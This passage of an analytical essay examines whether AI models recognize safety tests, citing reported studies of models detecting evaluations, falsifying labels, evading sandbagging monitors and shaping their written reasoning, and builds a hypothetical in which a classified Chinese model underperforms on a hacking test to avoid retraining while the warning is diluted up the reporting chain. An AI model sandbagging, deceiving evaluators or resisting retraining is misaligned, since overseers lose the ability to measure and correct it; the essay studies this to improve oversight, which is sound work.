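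A model can behave differently in tests only if it can tell a test from real work, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 percent of the time and the strongest about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three American model families, the newest model did best.

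Li and colleagues regard these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being prompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Nobody has checked this assumption, and it is an awkward one because the study asks whether models might mislead their testers.

Chinese models recognize tests too. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, an independent testing firm, saw signs of recognition in 60 percent of tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17 percent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The firm told a newspaper that Western companies had invested more in research on the problem, while Chinese ones had concentrated on raising scores. A low figure may only mean that a model puts less of its recognition in writing. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 did not always do so.

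It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which Apollo had models label research data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence either way, because across its tests Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on how long it could think. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

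Bad results are also weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute. It often reasoned that its surroundings might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this had influenced its behavior. The engineer's team leader could raise the same doubt about the 31 bad results.

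Developers can partly remedy this by replaying real work. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and got 34 serious warnings about Astra, compared with 73 about its predecessor. Astra still did much better than its predecessor when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model seemed to suspect a test. Anthropic found no sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, when it monitored its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5. Sandbagging in ordinary work therefore seems uncommon, at least where anyone has checked.

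The engineer's best evidence is the two transcripts, but a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable as a record. When OpenAI told models how to phrase their reasoning, Astra complied 61 percent of the time in passages of similar length, compared with 16 percent for its predecessor and 2 percent for the model before that. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then answered correctly. When testers asked it to underperform in secret, it got past monitors built to catch that behavior. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a hard problem inside unrelated text.

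After a week of this the engineer puts the chance that the model is really hiding its ability at 30 percent.

### Five versions of one finding

She knows both scores and has read the transcripts. She fears being wrong, since a false alarm eight weeks before the deadline would be held against her for years. Because the work is classified, she can't ask a friend at DeepSeek whether his model does the same thing. Waiting for better evidence would feel responsible, but it would use up the time left to act. Instead she writes a page to her team leader.

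The team leader knows the test and the schedule. A proper investigation would take six weeks, and he fears being the reason for a delay. He can accurately call the result an anomaly. He then removes the sentence about retraining from the standard instructions. The model now scores about 68 every time, so he marks the anomaly as fixed. But he has changed only the test, and nobody will see the behavior now that the test leaves out the one condition that produced it.

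Retraining the model until the two scores matched might only have taught it to hide better. In June, after reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had a similar worry about later models and thought ruling it out would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

The head of the institute signed for the October date. He knows there was an anomaly, and he has heard in the corridor what the engineer thinks it was. He fears the ministry will give the project to a rival institute. He isn't comfortable writing "fixed" after what he has heard, so he writes that one question about test conditions is under study, and asks three people to look into it after the holiday. If something goes wrong, he can show that he was studying the question, and otherwise nobody will remember the phrase.

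The ministry official who receives his report understands budgets and power grids. The words "under study" don't require the ministry to do anything, and if the official asked about them, the official might not understand the answer. The official also fears telling the leadership that its date is in doubt. But it is easy to understand from the report that the model solves 68 exercises, when the plan called for 40.

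| Who writes | What goes up |
|---|---|
| Engineer | The model solves 31 exercises when a high score would cost it the skill, and 68 otherwise. It may be hiding what it can do. |
| Team leader | An anomaly in the hacking test came from the wording of the instructions. Fixed. |
| Head of the institute | Testing is complete, with 68 exercises solved. One question about test conditions is under study. |
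| Ministry | The model solves 68 exercises, against a plan of 40. |
| Leader's office | On schedule for October 1, and stronger than planned. |

The leader has received half of the engineer's finding, and it is the half that pleases him.

### Unlike a bad harvest or a new disease

An official who doubts a grain report can check the granary, and in the Wuhan outbreak a laboratory had identified a new coronavirus before the end of 2019. But more testing of the AI may not settle what the 31 means.

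The test result also has no victims, whereas people fell ill in Wuhan and went missing in Zhengzhou. An institute head who leaves a suspicion out of his report hasn't hidden deaths or falsified casualty figures, so he is unlikely to see himself as concealing anything.

Secrecy prevents outside evidence like the patient in Thailand from emerging, because a classified model stays on the institute's network until the ministry connects it to the power grid.

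Because of the rivalry with the United States, an engineer who asks for a six-week pause can seem to be proposing to give the Americans a six-week advantage. A county that admits to a poor harvest gives a foreign power no such advantage. The leader himself may see the pause this way. He might understand the full warning and still decide that falling behind is the greater danger.

The same result is also evidence of success. A model that can recognize a test, work out how a high score would hurt it and underperform by just the right amount is more capable than anyone had planned. This makes the result attractive in a way that a famine is not. In ChinaTalk's scenario of a secret Chinese model, the security services overrule other ministries to keep the model because its hacking ability is useful to them.

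The engineer's evidence is easier to check than a doctor's, because anyone with access to the model can repeat her experiment in an afternoon, with and without the sentence, as often as they like. If the leader sent one competent outsider to the institute with her page, the outsider would know by evening whether the gap existed, even if its cause was still unclear.

### If the model had produced something forbidden

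Suppose that in the same week the model, asked about June 4, 1989, gives an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square. Everyone in the reporting chain knows what the leader would think of that answer. The institute has test questions to detect such answers and a procedure for correcting them, and it has no reason to fear that a superior will ask for better evidence.

Much of China's AI regulation is aimed at this kind of failure. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes rules that give the authorities access to training data and model parameters and require models to "reflect socialist core values." In the engineer's rule, q is 1 because nobody doubts what the model wrote, and d might be 0.9 because the next person to ask the model will get the same answer. With r at 2 and P at 100, the left side is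 2 + 90 = 92, far above a cost of 10.

By contrast, no one takes offense when a model hides an ability. A model that solves 31 hacking exercises looks safer than one that solves 68, so a falsely low score would reassure a reviewer checking for dangerous skills.

Chinese AI governance in late 2026 is partly about safety in the Western sense, so Remler is too sweeping in concluding that it is only an instrument of political control. TC260's newest framework describes models that deceive their evaluators, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Officials have the power to inspect a model for forbidden text, and they could use it to look for hidden abilities too. But they would need to know there was something to look for, and the rules for public AI services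 do not cover a model that the public cannot use.

### Paying the head of the institute to speak

The head of the institute changes the warning most, because he is the last person who has heard it in full and understands it. He decides by the engineer's rule, with the reward r at 2, the cost c at 10 and the penalty P at 100. He shares the engineer's estimate that q is 0.3. But d, the chance that somebody later traces his silence to him, is only 0.1, because "under study" gives him a good excuse. The left side of the rule is then 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than 10, so he stays silent.

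If the leader raises the reward to 12, the left side becomes 12 + 3 = 15, and the subordinate reports. The table shows how easily the leader could undo this incentive and what effect a much harsher penalty would have.

| What the leader offers | Expected reward | Expected penalty for silence | Total, against a cost of 10 | Does he report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 2 | 3 | 5 | No |
| 12 for any serious alarm | 12 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
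| 12 if the alarm proves real, otherwise 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | No |
| 12 for any alarm, but he thinks there is a 40 percent chance of getting it and otherwise expects 2 | 6 | 3 | 9 | No |
| The old reward, with a penalty ten times as large | 2 | 30 | 32 | Yes |

The leader therefore has to reward the report itself, before anybody knows whether the alarm is real, and the head of the institute has to think the reward is more likely than not to come. A promise in a speech would probably not persuade him. The leader could postpone the deadline in writing on the day a report arrived and leave the same man in charge of the project. He would also have to promote somebody whose alarm had turned out to be false, and make sure the other institutes heard about it. Doing this once would help, but a cautious official would want to see it several times, including after an alarm that had embarrassed the leader.

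A reward of 12 is expensive, and because it exceeds the whole cost of reporting, the head of the institute would gain by passing on alarms he knew to be worthless. With a reward of 8, he would report only when he thought the chance of a real problem was above 20 percent. A leader with only one program to watch might still prefer to pay 12 and have a few trusted scientists sort through the false alarms.

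Egorov and Sonin argue that a ruler also struggles to make credible promises because nobody can hold him to them. He could rely less on his word by deciding in advance which results must be reported to him. Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Lab sort test results by "yellow lines", which are early warning indicators, and "red lines", which mark intolerable results. Suppose a gap of 20 exercises between two versions of a test counted as a yellow line, and the scores went straight to an outside office. The head of the institute would then have nothing to decide, and reporting would do him less harm because he was only following a rule. But somebody has to run the second version of the test, and an institute that disliked yellow lines could stop running it.

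### Why the warning might get through

The Party has its own reasons to fear this hazard. Chinese leaders tolerated false growth figures for decades because the figures did not threaten their rule. Remler warns Americans about Chinese AI by describing a party-state that accepts no independent centers of power. That same intolerance should make its leaders unwilling to run their power grid on a system that might not obey them. Xi has called publicly for early warning of AI risks. In Asia Society's report on the Shanghai conference, Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and recalled a leading AI safety researcher joking that he could have written them.

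The field is also small enough for the center to follow. A state program might be a single institute, whose head the leader could question in person, as Zhou Enlai questioned his rocket engineers. ChinaTalk describes China's top AI researchers as a tight circle, in which news of a strange result might reach a well-connected professor without passing through the ministry. It also says that companies regularly talk informally with regulators, and predicts that a company with a dangerously capable model would mention it before release for fear of a later crackdown.

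Some scientists can speak to senior officials. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe how a group of them founded the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues think the group may already have influenced what Xi says about AI. But its members would not necessarily know what happened inside a classified institute, and when Singer and colleagues wrote, the association mainly represented China abroad and showed little sign of testing Chinese models.

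Heads of laboratories can also reach top leaders. Within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi. But he was invited because of his success, and someone who has just impressed the leader has more to lose by reporting a problem.

Fear may be the strongest reason to escalate. A minister who hid a dangerous fault in a program that the leader cared about personally might face prison, so the table includes a penalty of 1,000. That penalty is enough to make the head of the institute report, even at a one-in-ten risk of exposure. But if he expects the same punishment for reporting the fault, as officials might have concluded after Wuhan, c might rise to 40 and he would again stay silent.

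Fear of responsibility could also push the warning upward. In one of ChinaTalk's scenarios, officials told to evaluate a powerful model before releasing it keep evaluating it for months, because nobody wants to answer for what happens after release. A ministry official who understood the engineer's page might likewise send it up so that somebody else would have to decide. But by the time the page reaches the ministry, it contains nothing that needs a decision, so the official doesn't send it up.

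### Why it might stop

No regulator in China could force the issue against the wishes of a powerful ministry. Regulators there answer to the same leadership as the institutions they oversee, and they tend to act after a political signal. In November 2020 they halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized them in public. Regulators can act quickly once the central leadership wants something stopped, but this is less help to an engineer whose warning is meant to inform the leadership's decision.

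Triolo finds the same weakness among the testers. Shanghai AI Lab may be China's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but it also builds models, does commercial work and depends on government support. He sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to other developers' unreleased models, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. Responsibility within the government is also scattered. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) names at least eight bodies that help govern frontier AI, from the CAC to the armed forces, so an official at any of them could reasonably assume that another body was responsible for the warning.

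China enforces its AI rules in campaigns, with weeks of intense inspection followed by long quiet periods. For the head of the institute, d might be 0.5 during a campaign and 0.1 afterward. With his original reward and penalty, he would report during the campaign, since 2 + 15 is more than 10, and stay silent afterward. Whether the leader heard about the model could then depend on when the engineer ran her test.

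The people who could explain the danger would put their own work at risk by doing so. One ChinaTalk contributor worries that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government "also has a horse in the AI race". The head of the institute would be asking the leader to doubt the project that gives him his budget, computing power and standing. If the leader closed the project, the institute's rivals would inherit all three. Even an honest scientist can persuade himself that he should understand the problem better before reporting it, and that he needs the project to continue to do so.

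Local priorities do little to offset this. Alvin Wang Graylin reports in the same Asia Society collection that officials below the central level are consistently judged on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A program that the center ran directly might have different priorities, but it would still draw its managers from the same system.

### The nuclear regulator

China's civil nuclear industry is the best reason to doubt that one-party rule by itself prevents honest reporting of technical hazards. The country runs about 60 power reactors, none of which has had a serious accident. Its regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, is no more politically independent than the CAC, since it belongs to the environment ministry. But that ministry does not build or run reactors, unlike the one that long housed the Soviet regulator. Inspectors work at the plants,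 and operators must report specified events by fixed deadlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some civilian facilities and has sent teams to review the regulator.

The center has also shown that it will slow this industry. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half while inspectors checked the existing ones. Operators learned that an accident at someone else's plant could halt their own projects, which gave the whole industry a reason to want problems found early.

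The public is less well informed than the regulator. In 2021 damaged fuel rods at the Taishan plant in Guangdong released radioactive gas into a reactor's cooling water. CNN reported this in June after obtaining a letter to the American government from Framatome, a French company that had helped build the plant. The Chinese regulator then confirmed that about five of more than 60,000 rods were damaged and said the gas was within permitted limits. The operator shut the reactor down at the end of July. The regulator already knew about the damage, so upward reporting had apparently worked at least as far as the regulator.

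An AI institute could copy some of this. The center could station inspectors from a different ministry there and specify in writing which test results they had to see. The instruments would be harder to copy, since no sensor shows whether a model is holding back. A secret program would also exclude foreign reviewers and suppliers such as Framatome. China's nuclear safety law leaves military nuclear work to separate rules, and a classified institute whose model hunts for security flaws would probably be treated as military too.
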